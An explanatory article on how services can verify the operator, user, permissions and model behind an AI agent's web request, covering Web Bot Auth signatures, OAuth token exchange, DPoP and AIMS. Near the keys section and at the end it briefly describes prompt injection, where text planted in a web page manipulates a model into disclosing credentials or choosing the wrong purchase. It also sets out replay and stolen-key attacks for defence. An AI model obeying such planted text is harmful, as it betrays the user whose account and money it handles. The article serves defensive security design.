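# Proving which human and which model stand behind an AI agent's request

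## What a verifier wants to know, and what a signature proves

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as sending requests to websites. People and companies use agents to search, book, buy and fill in forms at services designed mainly for human visitors. Agent identity is the part of computer security that covers what these services can establish about who runs an agent, who it acts for, and what it is allowed to do.

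Most of the tools for proving who is behind a request are older than AI agents. Passwords let people into their accounts. OAuth, a family of standards, lets an application into someone's account without the password. Digital signatures show where a message came from. Standards bodies are now adapting these tools to agents, but so far each has taken on only part of the job. The charter of the *Web Bot Auth* working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) covers proof of which agent sent a request but leaves out proof of which person the agent serves. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a project on agents inside companies and agencies and postpones the harder case of outside agents from untrusted sources.

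An ordinary purchase belongs to that harder case. Suppose that Alice asks an assistant to buy her a train ticket for at most 120 euros. Company A runs the assistant's software and holds its keys, which makes Company A the operator. The assistant uses a model from laboratory M. Alice is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts and whom others can hold to account. The assistant finds a seat for 95 euros and sends a request to the website of a rail company, where Alice has an account. The rail company is the verifier, the service that receives the request and checks whatever proofs come with it. It may want to know:

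1. Who operates this software? (Company A.)
2. For whom does it act? (Alice.)
3. What did that person allow? (One train ticket, for 120 euros or less.)
4. Which model chose the action? (One from laboratory M.)
5. Is this exact request the one that somebody signed? (A seat at 95 euros, bought once.)

A true answer to one of these leaves the others open. Company A may be just who it claims to be while its assistant has misunderstood Alice. Alice may have allowed a purchase, and a thief may have copied the request and sent it a second time. The model is the loosest link of all, because thousands of operators can run the same one. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, keep four things apart for this reason: the trained model, the agent that someone has configured from it, the running process, and the authority that a person has passed on. (Proof of the model is also a different kind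 of problem, one about what ran on a distant computer.)

Other writers give shorter lists. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want a third party to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that the human permitted the action. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers, would have a service check the operator's signature and the person's permission, then apply its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the customer. He adds those limits because some agents will arrive through the customer's own browser with no proof, and the service won't be able to tell them from the customer.

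### Why a rail company would ask

Liability is perhaps the strongest reason. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks who is responsible when an agent books a trip and exceeds its budget. If the assistant bought a seat at 180 euros, Alice, Company A and the rail company would each have a reason to blame another, and a record of what Alice allowed would do much to settle the dispute. Otsuka and colleagues, writing in April 2026, found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, so the law offers little help so far.

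Attackers also use agents' names for fraud. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports, from figures by the security vendor Cequence, that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent in one week of October 2026. All of them went to the sign-in page and failed. The visitors were attackers testing stolen passwords in bulk, and they made about one and a half times as many visits as Cequence counted from genuine agents across five industries that week.

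Sites also want to set access rules. The rail company might welcome booking assistants, charge companies that copy its fares, and block a bot that has caused trouble before. It also needs an audit trail, a record that lets someone work out later what happened. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an IETF draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), would require services to log at least the agent, the person or system behind it, the action it asked for, the decision and the time. It is harder to link such a record to a human's consent so firmly that nobody can later deny the consent, and Booth and colleagues list this among their open questions.

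Not everything a verifier wants to know requires a name. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026), an IETF draft, points out that a site under a flood of requests only needs to spot the abusive behaviour, whoever is behind it. Most agent visits also carry low stakes. In a Cequence sample of 281,627 visits, 85% consisted of reading pages or comparing products, and about one in seven went on to booking, buying, signing in or managing an account. A rail company has good reason to ask who is paying for a ticket, but little reason to ask who is reading the timetable. Identifying Alice also puts her privacy at risk, since a reliable identifier would let others link her errands to one another.

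### Why the older signs fail

Websites have relied for years on a few rough signs of who is visiting. One is the User-Agent, a line of text in each web request in which the sending software names itself. The sender can write anything there, and Nottingham calls it "trivially spoofed". The password thieves at the marketplace used a real agent's name. Pogorelec also describes the reverse, automated traffic posing as a normal desktop browser. It appeared at a telecom carrier the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September 2026. The traffic signed in to customers' accounts, passed the second login check, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. A browser update exposed it. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, while this traffic went from almost none to around 98% in some 48 hours, which suggests one operator updating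 a fleet of machines. The carrier identified the automation from statistics over many visits and could not have done so from any single request.

An agent may have an innocent reason for such a disguise. Meunier and Major (2026) note in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent built on the Chromium browser may identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

IP addresses are harder to fake, but they identify only an internet connection. If Company A rents its servers, the address belongs to a cloud provider, and Meunier and Major find little that ties the address to the company renting the servers. If Company A moves to another provider, it loses any reputation it had built up. If the rail company blocks the address, it also blocks everyone else who uses it, then or later. An assistant working inside Alice's own browser would show the address of her home connection.

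API keys are secret strings that a service gives to the software it wants to admit. Kasselman and colleagues call fixed keys an antipattern for agent identity, because anyone who obtains one can use it and because they are awkward to replace. Such keys are common, though. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities. An API key also requires a prior arrangement between the two sides, and Company A can hardly make one with every website Alice might want to visit. Even with an arrangement, the rail company knows at best whom it gave the key to. The key, the address and the User-Agent line contain no information about Alice's 120 euros or the model, and none of them depends on the content of the request.

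### Keys, signatures and certificates

A digital signature depends on the content of the message. Company A generates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, such as "one seat, 95 euros". Anyone can use the public key to check the signature against the message. If somebody changes 95 to 115 in transit, the check fails, and without the private key nobody can feasibly compute a signature that passes.

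Meunier and Major, whose draft covers web requests signed by an agent's provider, explain that a valid signature proves only that a holder of a key published at a certain web address signed the covered parts of the message. The rail company cannot tell from it who operates the agent, whether the agent is malicious, or whether anyone authorized the request. Company A may hold the key, but so may a careless contractor or a thief with a copy. Kasselman and colleagues insist that the AI model itself must never have access to the agent's keys and passwords, because an attacker could plant text in a web page that manipulates the model into disclosing them.

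A signature protects only the parts of a message that the signer chooses to cover. In Meunier and Major's scheme, the minimum includes the name of the site but not the page, the price or the rest of the order. A signature over only this minimum is valid for any request to that site until it expires, and Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. If Company A signs only the minimum, the rail company can conclude that somebody with the key recently signed a message for its site, but not that they signed for a seat at 95 euros.

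A valid signature does not show who controls the key. A certificate can provide evidence of this. It is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. Its reliability depends on the issuer's checks and the security of the issuer's own key. The certificates behind the padlock in a web browser usually show only that the applicant controlled a domain name, which a swindler can buy for a few euros. Past use of the key can also provide evidence. If the same key signed last month's orders and nobody complained, the rail company has some reason to trust today's order, even if it knows nothing else about the signer.

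### Tokens, replay and zero-knowledge proofs

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a security token as a set of information for sharing identity and security facts between separate systems. In the train ticket example, it might be a small file, signed by the rail company's login server, that lets whoever presents it buy tickets on Alice's account for the next ten minutes.

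A bearer token works for whoever presents it, so a thief who finds one in a log file can use it. Under proof of possession, the issuer ties the token to a public key and the sender must also sign with the matching private key, so a stolen token is useless on its own. *Back to the Future* (2026), by two NIST identity specialists, recommends proof of possession to protect against token theft and adds that people often leave tokens and API keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

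A thief without any key can still do damage by capturing a complete signed request and sending it again, which is called replay. The signature on the second copy is as valid as on the first, so unless the rail company has some defence, Alice pays for two seats. The usual defences are a short expiry time and a one-time number inside the signed message, which the rail company remembers and won't accept again.

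Signatures and tokens tend to reveal everything they cover, but a zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the rail company has a cheaper fare for people under 26, and Alice's phone holds her birth date, signed by her government. The phone can compute a proof that the government signed a birth date recent enough for the fare. The rail company checks the proof with the government's public key and learns neither the date nor Alice's name. It still has to trust that the government recorded the right date.

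### Acting for Alice, or as Alice

Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization establishes what they may do. Company A's signature helps with authentication, while the 120-euro limit is a matter of authorization. Flanagan argues that each is possible without the other. Knowing which software sent a request tells a service very little about whether to grant it, and a service can sometimes confirm that an agent has the authority to act without learning who gave it. Paper train tickets work this way, since the barrier opens for anyone with a valid ticket.

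Jones and colleagues distinguish two ways the assistant can use Alice's rights. Under delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity, and the rail company understands that it acts for Alice. Under impersonation, the assistant receives a credential that identifies only Alice, and the rail company can't tell the two apart within the rights that the credential gives. An issuer can grant impersonation deliberately, without any trickery, and can limit it to one purchase or a few minutes. The rail company's log will later show the assistant acting for Alice in the first case, but only Alice in the second.

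| How the assistant gets in | Customer in the log | Software in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's password, which she gave to it | Alice | Whatever the User-Agent line names, perhaps a desktop browser |
| A token for impersonation | Alice | Nothing to set the assistant apart from her |
| A token for delegation | Alice | Company A's assistant, as the party acting for her |
| Company A's signature and no token | Nobody | The web address where Company A publishes its key |

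In the example of the 180-euro seat, if the assistant used a password or an impersonation token, the log shows that Alice bought the seat. If she objects, she has to look for her evidence at Company A. The server that issued the impersonation token may have information about what happened, but Jones and colleagues do not require it to. With a delegation token, the rail company can at least see that an assistant made the purchase, and whose assistant it was. The token does not show that the assistant broke a limit unless the issuer wrote the limit into it.

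Giving an agent the password is the worst of these arrangements, and consumers can easily fall into it. The NIST specialists report that people commonly give agents their personal and work passwords, and they expect this practice to spread unless the secure method also becomes the easy one. They consider the problem harder with consumers than inside companies, because a business has little or no control over the agents its customers choose.

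Conversely, if a request carries an operator's signature but no token, the rail company can recognise Company A but can't tell which of its customers sent the assistant. If one of those customers misbehaves, the rail company must either tolerate it or block Company A entirely, including Alice. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare, a company that runs and protects a large share of websites, complains that sites see the agent and never the person. One remedy Rijo describes is a Hashed User ID, a scrambled account number that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent.

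## Web Bot Auth: web requests signed with the operator's key

An operator that wants websites to recognise its agent can sign the agent's requests under a protocol called Web Bot Auth. The operator publishes its public key on its website, where any site that receives a signed request can fetch it. OpenAI, Google and Meta have begun to sign requests this way, and several security firms that filter traffic for websites check the signatures automatically.

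### From a general standard to one for bots

Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard that the IETF published in February 2024 as RFC 9421. HTTP is the format in which browsers and websites exchange requests and responses. A request often passes through several machines on its way to a site, and some of them alter it, for example by adding a line or reordering part of the address. Any such change would invalidate a signature over every byte. *Signing HTTP Messages* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2020), an early draft of the standard, allowed for these changes and for signers who do not know the whole message. The signer therefore chooses which parts to cover and lists them next to the signature.

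Outside AI, Mastodon and other servers in the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites, also use the standard to sign the messages they send one another. *A reasonably practical guide to validating RFC 9421 HTTP Signatures for ActivityPub* (Eden, 2026) was written for programmers who had been struggling to read these signatures.

Meunier (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, brought the idea of signing bot traffic to the IETF's HTTP group on 15 May 2025 with two drafts. One proposed a fixed address where a bot's operator publishes its keys, and the other proposed a way to authenticate crawlers with those keys. Agent companies had their own reason to want signed traffic. According to a set of IETF slides from 2025, security systems spend much of their effort on detecting automation because abuse so often depends on it, and agents are "guilty by association".

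The IETF chartered a working group in October 2025, and on 1 September 2026 the group adopted a merged text by Meunier and Major. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, counts about ten months in which the group had no documents of its own while companies were already running the protocol in production. The text now belongs to the group but is not yet a standard. The September version is the latest and will expire in March 2027 unless the group replaces it.

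### One signed request

Meunier and Major illustrate the protocol with an agent that asks the site origin.example.com for a page. The request has three extra lines, called headers:

| Header | Contents in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | The address signer.example.com, under the label `sig` | Where the signer publishes its keys |
| `Signature-Input` | Two covered components, a creation time, an expiry time, a key identifier and the tag `web-bot-auth` | What the signer signed, for how long, and with which key |
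| `Signature` | A placeholder, `abc==` | The signature itself |

The covered components are `@authority`, the site's host name, and the signer's entry in `Signature-Agent`. Because the signature covers that entry, nobody can reuse the signature with another operator's address. The two times are 11,111 seconds apart, so the signature is valid for a little over three hours. The key identifier is a thumbprint, a short code that anyone can compute from the public key, so the operator cannot choose its own key labels. The tag lets a site ignore signatures made for other purposes.

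To sign a request, the agent's software writes the covered components into a short text, one per line, adds a last line with the times and other parameters, and signs the text. It doesn't send this text, so the site has to rebuild it from the request, and the check fails if the two versions differ by even one character. SeatGeek, a ticket seller that checks the signatures of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent with its own code, lists several mistakes that cause a mismatch: including the query (the part of an address after the question mark) in the path, putting a second pair of quotation marks around the `Signature-Agent` value, and assuming that the components always come in the same order. SeatGeek's engineers tracked down mismatches by running real requests from the agent through Cloudflare's published code and comparing the resulting text with their own.

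The operator publishes its public keys in a directory, a small file at a path that is the same on every website, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. The example directory in the draft contains one key, valid for thirty days, and lets sites keep a copy for a day. A site that receives a signed request then goes through these steps:

1. It reads the three headers, and may answer with an error if it cannot parse them.
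2. It sets aside signatures with a tag other than `web-bot-auth`.
3. It looks for the key among those it already holds for this particular `Signature-Agent` address. If it has none, it can fetch the directory over an encrypted connection, without following redirects.
4. It rebuilds the signed text, checks the signature with the key, and checks that the signature has not expired.
5. It classes the request as verified, invalid or unverified. A request is unverified if the site could not decide, perhaps because the directory failed to load.

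The lookup in step 3 has to use the address and the key together. If the rail company kept all the keys it fetched in one list, without regard to who published them, a swindler could get a key onto the list from their own address and then sign requests that name Company A's address. The key would match, and the rail company would attribute the requests to Company A. Company A couldn't notice or stop this, because the rail company would never consult Company A's directory.

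Fetching directories is also risky because a stranger chooses the address that the site's server will visit. Meunier and Major advise sites to limit file size and waiting time, and to refuse addresses inside their own network.

### What a valid signature establishes

After these steps, the rail company knows that somebody with a key published at a certain address signed the covered parts. Meunier and Major describe the link between address and key as "Whoever controls that URL says this key signs for it." The address identifies the agent, so Company A can publish a new key there every month and the rail company will still recognise its agent.

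When keys are published at the fixed path, the domain's owner vouches for them, because that path is reserved. Operators may also publish keys elsewhere on a website, but on a site where thousands of customers have their own pages, such an address might belong to any of them. Of the eight uses Meunier and Major discuss, six need only an address that stays the same, including rate limiting and grouping log entries. The other two need the domain: matching a crawler against the names in robots.txt, the file where a site sets out its rules for bots, and reading signed statements that an agent sends with its request.

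A dishonest operator can abandon an address with a bad reputation and set up a new one, and the protocol doesn't prevent this. Meunier and Major wrote the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. A site can therefore use signatures to admit agents it knows, but blocking addresses will do little against an operator determined to come back. The protocol also doesn't cover human users, authorization, delegation, or the sharing of agents' reputations between sites.

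They are just as cautious about unsigned requests. A missing signature is not evidence that the sender is a machine, a human or someone evading detection, and in their view the protocol gives a site no grounds to treat such requests differently. Loosemore is stricter. His first check on any consequential request is "No signature, no entry." That rule suits a service that opens a special entrance for agents. Applied everywhere, it would currently turn away genuine agents from Google and Meta, which sign only some of their requests.

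### What operators say about themselves

A rail company learns very little from an address if it has never dealt with the operator before. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that operators also publish a card, which is a file describing their agent. The card can include a name, a contact address, the purpose of the visits, the expected requests per second, and a `trigger` field that separates requests initiated by a user from autonomous crawling. Sites would find the cards through registries, which are plain lists of addresses. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* describes how a site can import keys from several registries at once, so that no single company has to decide which agents websites recognise.

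The operator writes the card itself, and nearly every field is optional. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious actors may enter properties that do not belong to them. A signature on the card would show that the key holder wrote it, but not that the contents are true. The `trigger` field describes the agent in general, so the rail company couldn't use it to learn whether a person asked for this ticket, or who that person was. The card proposal is also less mature than the protocol. The privacy section of the June 2026 draft contains only a placeholder and one paragraph on access logs.

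### Copied signatures and stolen keys

A signature that covers only the minimum, as in the draft's example, is valid for any request to the site until it expires. Operators can narrow it by also covering the method (whether the request reads a page or submits something), the path and the query. To protect the body of the request, which usually holds the contents of an order form, the agent has to compute a digest (a short fingerprint of the body), send it in a header and cover that header with the signature. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only read pages, and because agents would otherwise have to hold back each body until they had computed its digest. This is sensible for crawlers but a poor default for agents that buy things.

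The programmer Simon Willison published the headers that ChatGPT agent sent him in August 2025, which show how one large operator, OpenAI, handled these choices. The signature covered the host, the method, the path and the `Signature-Agent` line, and it expired after an hour. That coverage was well above the minimum, but it left out the query and the body. During that hour, anyone who obtained the headers could have sent a request to the same page with a different query or body and still passed the signature check. Encryption protects requests in transit, so the headers would have to be copied from a machine that handles them, such as a proxy or a log server. With the copied signature alone, a thief could pass as OpenAI's agent but not as a particular customer, because that would also require logging in.

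The headers also contained a nonce, a one-time value meant to prevent replay, but Web Bot Auth does not require sites to check it. Checking it would require a large site to look up and record each nonce in one step across all its servers. According to its August 2026 documentation, Cloudflare recommends including a nonce but does not check it. Cloudflare instead advises operators to let signatures expire quickly and says a minute is often enough, though a copy sent within that minute would still be accepted.

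Signing each request separately also uses more bandwidth. If an agent reuses one signature for many requests over a connection, compression lets it send the value once and refer back to it, whereas each new signature must be sent in full. Meunier and Major still list reusing a static signature across requests among the practices to avoid, since it amounts to a bearer token.

A stolen key is worse than a stolen signature because the thief can sign new requests at will. The protocol has no revocation, meaning no way to notify sites that a key is no longer good, so Company A can only remove the key from its directory and wait for each site to refresh its copy. In the example directory, where copies last one day, the thief might have a day. Taking the directory offline would not help, because sites are supposed to keep their stored keys when a directory fails to load. Otherwise a technical fault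 at Company A would lock its agents out everywhere. Meunier and Major name short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy, but this seems too hopeful for stolen keys. A short lifetime limits the use of a copied signature but does little against a thief who can make new signatures.

### Remote browsers and the person behind them

Many agents send their requests through a browser on a rented server. Another company may run the server, and that company can sign the requests too. In an example from Meunier and Major, the agent signs the method, host and path. The browser then signs the request it sends to the site, and its signature also covers the agent's signature. The site checks the two signatures separately.

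The two signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature. According to Meunier and Major, the outer signature does not express authorization, delegation or consent, so the pair does not establish a chain of permission from Alice to her agent to the browser. It does not even show that Alice's agent allowed the browser to act for it. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a separate specification that nobody has yet adopted.

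The agent in this example publishes its key at agent.alice.example. That address contains a person's name, which fits poorly with Meunier and Major's own advice on privacy. They suggest keys that stand for a role, a company or an automated service, because a key that belongs to one person identifies that person and lets sites track them. Earlier versions worded this advice in the IETF's formal language of requirements, but Meunier and Major have since reduced it to plain guidance. They also recommend against long-lived key identifiers that are the same everywhere, unless an operator really needs them.

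If Company A follows the advice and uses one key for all its customers, the shared key hides Alice among them, but it also hides a customer who tests stolen cards. Cloudflare, the company that did most to launch the protocol, now treats this as a gap to fill. Its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) introduces a joint effort to identify and manage agent traffic. Rijo reports that the effort is a coalition for "trusted agent delegation", with unnamed members, and that it will bring its work to standards bodies. Cloudflare's paper also sets out a four-level scale of user identity and a principle that users and sites should keep the same responsibilities towards each other when an agent stands between them.

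### Who signs and who checks

Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic to sites on its network is automated, so how Cloudflare handles signatures affects a large part of the web. It has long kept a list of verified bots, such as search crawlers, that its customers can let through as a group. In mid-2025 it began to accept signatures as proof that a visitor belongs on the list. In August 2025 Cloudflare added a category of signed agents, described in Lee's *The age of agents*. End users direct these agents, the agents' infrastructure signs the requests, and their operators accept Cloudflare's policy. The first were ChatGPT agent, Goose from the payments company Block, and the remote browsers Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

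Lee illustrates the difference with two Cloudflare products. The URL Scanner is a verified bot because one owner controls what it does. The remote browser product it runs on cannot be one because any customer can direct it. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* similarly lists the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it.

An operator must register its key directory with Cloudflare to get either status. Meunier and Major designed the protocol to work without a prior relationship between agent and site, and anyone can still check a signature without one. But a site that uses Cloudflare's categories depends on Cloudflare's admission policy as well as on cryptography, and critics such as Agent Community call this gatekeeping.

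OpenAI signs its requests more thoroughly than the other large agent operators. *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, OpenAI's help page for website owners, says that the cloud browser signs its requests as chatgpt.com and that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which protect or host websites, verify them automatically. OpenAI asks sites that work with HUMAN to let verified traffic into their sign-in and checkout pages. The same software appears in these firms' settings under several names, including "ChatGPT Agent" and "dots, OpenAI". The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry notes that its requests can carry the User-Agent line of an ordinary Chrome browser, so the signature identifies the sender more reliably.

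Google is more tentative. It added Google-Agent to its list of visiting software in March 2026 and, according to its *Changelog*, first published guidance on Web Bot Auth on 4 May. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that the company signs only some of the agent's requests, as agent.bot.goog, and asks sites to keep checking IP addresses too. For requests that need a quick answer, it suggests that a site respond first, check the signature afterwards and penalise the sender's later requests if the check fails. That would be adequate for a timetable request, but the rail company would not want to sell a seat before checking the signature.

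Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that Jérôme Segura of the security firm DataDome noticed signatures on requests from Muse, Meta's personal agent, from about 12 October 2026. Segura saw relatively few signed requests and described the signing as a test. Meta has not announced it, and its documentation for website owners still gave IP addresses as the only way to verify its bots.

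Rijo reports that Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run their agents, signs browser traffic with its own key, and that Amazon plans separate keys for each customer. Until then, a site can use the signature to verify that a request came through Amazon's service, but not which company's agent sent it. Cloudflare is experimenting with a partial remedy, a header in which a trusted platform names the operator it is working for. The header identifies the company but not the end user.

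The companies also disagree on how to write the `Signature-Agent` address. Older versions of the protocol gave it as a bare string, and the current draft requires a label in front of it. OpenAI documents the bare form and Google the labelled one. Cloudflare documents that verification fails for the labelled form. Going by these pages alone, Cloudflare would reject signatures from Google's agent, even though an engineer from each company worked on the draft. Either company may have updated its software since, but a small ticket seller writing its own check would have to support both forms.

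### The train ticket

Suppose Company A does everything well. Its assistant sends the rail company an order for one seat at 95 euros. It signs the host, the method, the path and a digest of the order, adds a nonce, and sets the signature to expire after a minute.

The rail company can then answer the question about the exact request, because it knows nobody has changed the seat or the price since Company A's software signed them. If it also records the nonce, it can reject a copy of the order instead of selling a second seat.

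The rail company can partly tell from the signature who operates the software. The signature leads to Company A's web address, which the rail company may know from earlier orders. The rail company has to establish by other means, such as a contract or a certificate, whether that address belongs to the firm Alice thinks she is dealing with. If Company A ran its assistant on AgentCore with the shared key, the signature would lead to Amazon instead.

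The request contains no information about the model from laboratory M. Neither the protocol nor the proposed agent card has a field for a model. If Company A switched to another laboratory's model, its signatures would look the same.

The protocol allows an agent to add further headers and sign them, for instance one that states its purpose. Visa uses the same kind of signature in its Trusted Agent Protocol for card payments. Company A could add a signed header stating that a customer has approved a ticket for up to 120 euros. But the header would carry only Company A's signature, so the rail company would have to take Company A's word for what Alice allowed.

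## OAuth token exchange: one token that names the user and the agent

With OAuth, the rail company can ask Alice what she allows instead of taking Company A's word for it. The assistant sends her browser to the rail company's authorization server, which issues tokens. She signs in and sees a page asking whether Company A's assistant may buy tickets on her account. If she agrees, the server gives the assistant a short code, which the assistant trades for an access token. The token has an expiry time and a scope, which is a list of labels for what the token permits. The assistant attaches the token to each request to the ticket service.

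An access token of this kind can already name both the user, in a field called `sub`, and the agent, in one called `client_id`, as Kasselman and colleagues do. This works well if the program that asked for Alice's consent also buys the ticket. But Company A's app might ask for consent and leave the purchase to a separate booking assistant, which might use another firm's seat-search service. If the app passed its own token to them, each could do everything Alice allowed the app to do, and the rail company's log would show only the app.

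### One token for another

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the IETF published in January 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program trade a token it holds for one that suits the next step. Suppose Company A's app holds a token for viewing, buying and cancelling Alice's tickets, and the booking assistant needs to buy one. Under the standard by Jones and colleagues, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The assistant sends the authorization server a subject token, which describes Alice, and an actor token, which describes the assistant. It can also name the service where it will use the new token and the scope it needs.
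2. The server may require the assistant to authenticate itself. The standard leaves this to each deployment, but warns that without this check a thief with one token can trade it for others.
3. The server checks that both tokens are valid. The rules for this depend on the type of token, and the standard does not set them.
4. The server can look in the subject token for a `may_act` claim. A claim is a single statement in a token, and this one names a party that may act for Alice. If it names some other company's assistant, the server can refuse.
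5. The server decides whether its policy allows the requested service and scope. It then issues a new token or returns an error.

The assistant must send the subject token, but the actor token is optional. If it leaves out the actor token, the server can issue only an impersonation token. Even if it sends both, the server's policy decides whether the new token names the assistant.

An impersonation token for Alice's purchase might contain these claims:

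```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.rail.example",
  "aud": "https://tickets.rail.example",
  "exp": 1796472600,
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "buy"
}
```

Here `iss` is the server that issued the token, `aud` is the service that should accept it, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The delegation token has one more claim:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.rail.example",
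  "aud": "https://tickets.rail.example",
  "exp": 1796472600,
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "buy",
  "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.company-a.example" }
}
```

The `act` claim names the party now acting for Alice, whereas the `may_act` claim in the subject token authorized that party in advance. The delegation token lets the ticket service log the assistant's identity, limit what assistants may buy, or ask Alice to confirm.

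The authorization server, not Alice or the assistant, signs both tokens. The delegation token therefore proves to the ticket service that the rail company's own server accepted the assistant as acting for Alice. That is enough inside one company, but it is weaker evidence if Alice tells her bank that she never agreed, because the rail company can offer only a statement by its own server.

Neither token includes the amounts 95 euros or 120 euros. Each service defines its own scope labels, so the rail company could create one for purchases up to 120 euros, but another railway would not recognize it. Until the token expires, the assistant can use it for any purchase that the label `buy` covers.

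An exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Alice withdraws her consent a minute later, the app's token may stop working while the assistant's token stays valid until it expires. Companies can build a way to pass the withdrawal on, but the standard does not include one.

The rail company already knows Alice, so it learns little from the token beyond which assistant she uses. The privacy risk is greater elsewhere, and Jones and colleagues advise issuers to put as little information as possible in a token and to consider using a pseudonym for the user. An issuer can also send an opaque token, a meaningless string that the ticket service has to look up at the authorization server. Kasselman and colleagues prefer this where a token should reveal little. But the authorization server then learns when and where Alice's assistant uses the token.

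### When Alice signs in somewhere else

This works only if the ticket service trusts the server that issued the token. If Alice is travelling for work and signs in through her employer's server, the rail company has no reason to accept that server's token, or even to know that the server exists.

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the assistant can use a token from the employer to get one from the rail company. The assistant first finds the address of the rail company's authorization server. It then exchanges its token at the employer's server for a grant, a signed statement about Alice addressed to the rail company's server. The rail company's server checks the grant with the employer's public key, works out which customer it refers to, and issues its own access token. The assistant uses that token to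 buy the ticket.

The two servers may use different names for Alice, and either can translate them. They can also remove details. In one of the draft's examples, a bank tells a payment gateway a customer's transaction limit but not that the account is premium. The draft does not define a format for the translated claims, so both sides have to agree beforehand on what they mean. It also warns that companies may interpret the protocol differently, which would leave users with little idea of what data the companies share.

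This works only if the rail company trusts the employer's key and the employer's right to speak for Alice. Chaining reduces the number of these trust arrangements but does not eliminate them. If the rail company trusts an identity provider, a firm that signs people in for other services, it need not make a separate arrangement with every agent operator that uses that provider. Companies that buy business software already work this way, with one employee login for many products. A consumer website such as the rail company's takes a greater risk, because it would be letting an outside firm decide who may spend money from Alice's account.

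The grant is a bearer token, so anyone who stole it could use it. Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest short lifetimes (one minute in their example), a single use, and a check on the software that presents the grant. They also advise the second server not to issue refresh tokens, which let a program get new access tokens without asking again, because the assistant could then continue after Alice had logged out at her employer. By August 2026 the draft had reached the RFC Editor's queue, the last step before publication as a standard.

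### Tying a token to a key

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines proof of possession for OAuth that requires no special support from the network connection.

The assistant creates a pair of keys and sends the public key with its token request, in a small signed message called a proof. The authorization server ties the new token to that key. From then on, every request needs the token and a fresh proof, which contains:

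- the method and address of the request, without the query;
- the time and a unique identifier, as defences against replay;
- a digest of the access token;
- a one-time value from the server, if the server sent one.

The ticket service checks the signature, compares these details with the request, and confirms that the token is bound to the signing key. A copied proof is of little use to a thief because it works only for one address and for a short time.

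DPoP also helps against a dishonest service, which could take a bearer token it receives and try it at other services. Fett and colleagues note that issuers could prevent this by limiting each token to one service but have often found that too cumbersome. With DPoP, the dishonest service lacks the key it would need to use the token elsewhere.

DPoP does not stop malicious code inside the assistant from using the key along with the token. A proof covers neither the query nor the body, so DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to protect the seat and the price. It also can't replace authentication, because anyone can create a pair of keys. Three years after DPoP was published, adoption is still modest. Schwenkschuster and colleagues write that bearer tokens remain the predominant type.

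### The agent as a workload

An actor token is only as reliable as the process that gave it to the assistant. Kasselman and colleagues describe such a process, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which combines existing standards and adds no new protocol. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group has adopted their draft, which is now draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

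A workload is a running program, such as a nightly payroll job, that needs access to other programs. AIMS treats an agent as a workload and gives it exactly one identifier, written like a web address. The booking assistant's identifier might be `spiffe://company-a.example/booking`, in the format of SPIFFE, a scheme companies already use for internal services.

When the assistant starts, Company A's system checks what code is running and where, sometimes using hardware evidence from the chip. If the result satisfies Company A's policy, the system issues a short-lived credential that ties the assistant's identifier to a key, and renews it automatically. Someone who steals the key can use it only until the credential expires, so Company A does not depend on warning every service about the theft. The assistant also uses this credential, instead of a fixed secret, to authenticate to an authorization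 server.

AIMS keeps the credentials away from the language model, which it treats as an outside service that the agent calls. The assistant's software sends the model the conversation and the results so far, the model chooses a tool, and the software makes the request with the credentials added. A web page with planted instructions may still lead the model to choose the wrong train, and the software would then send an authenticated request for it.

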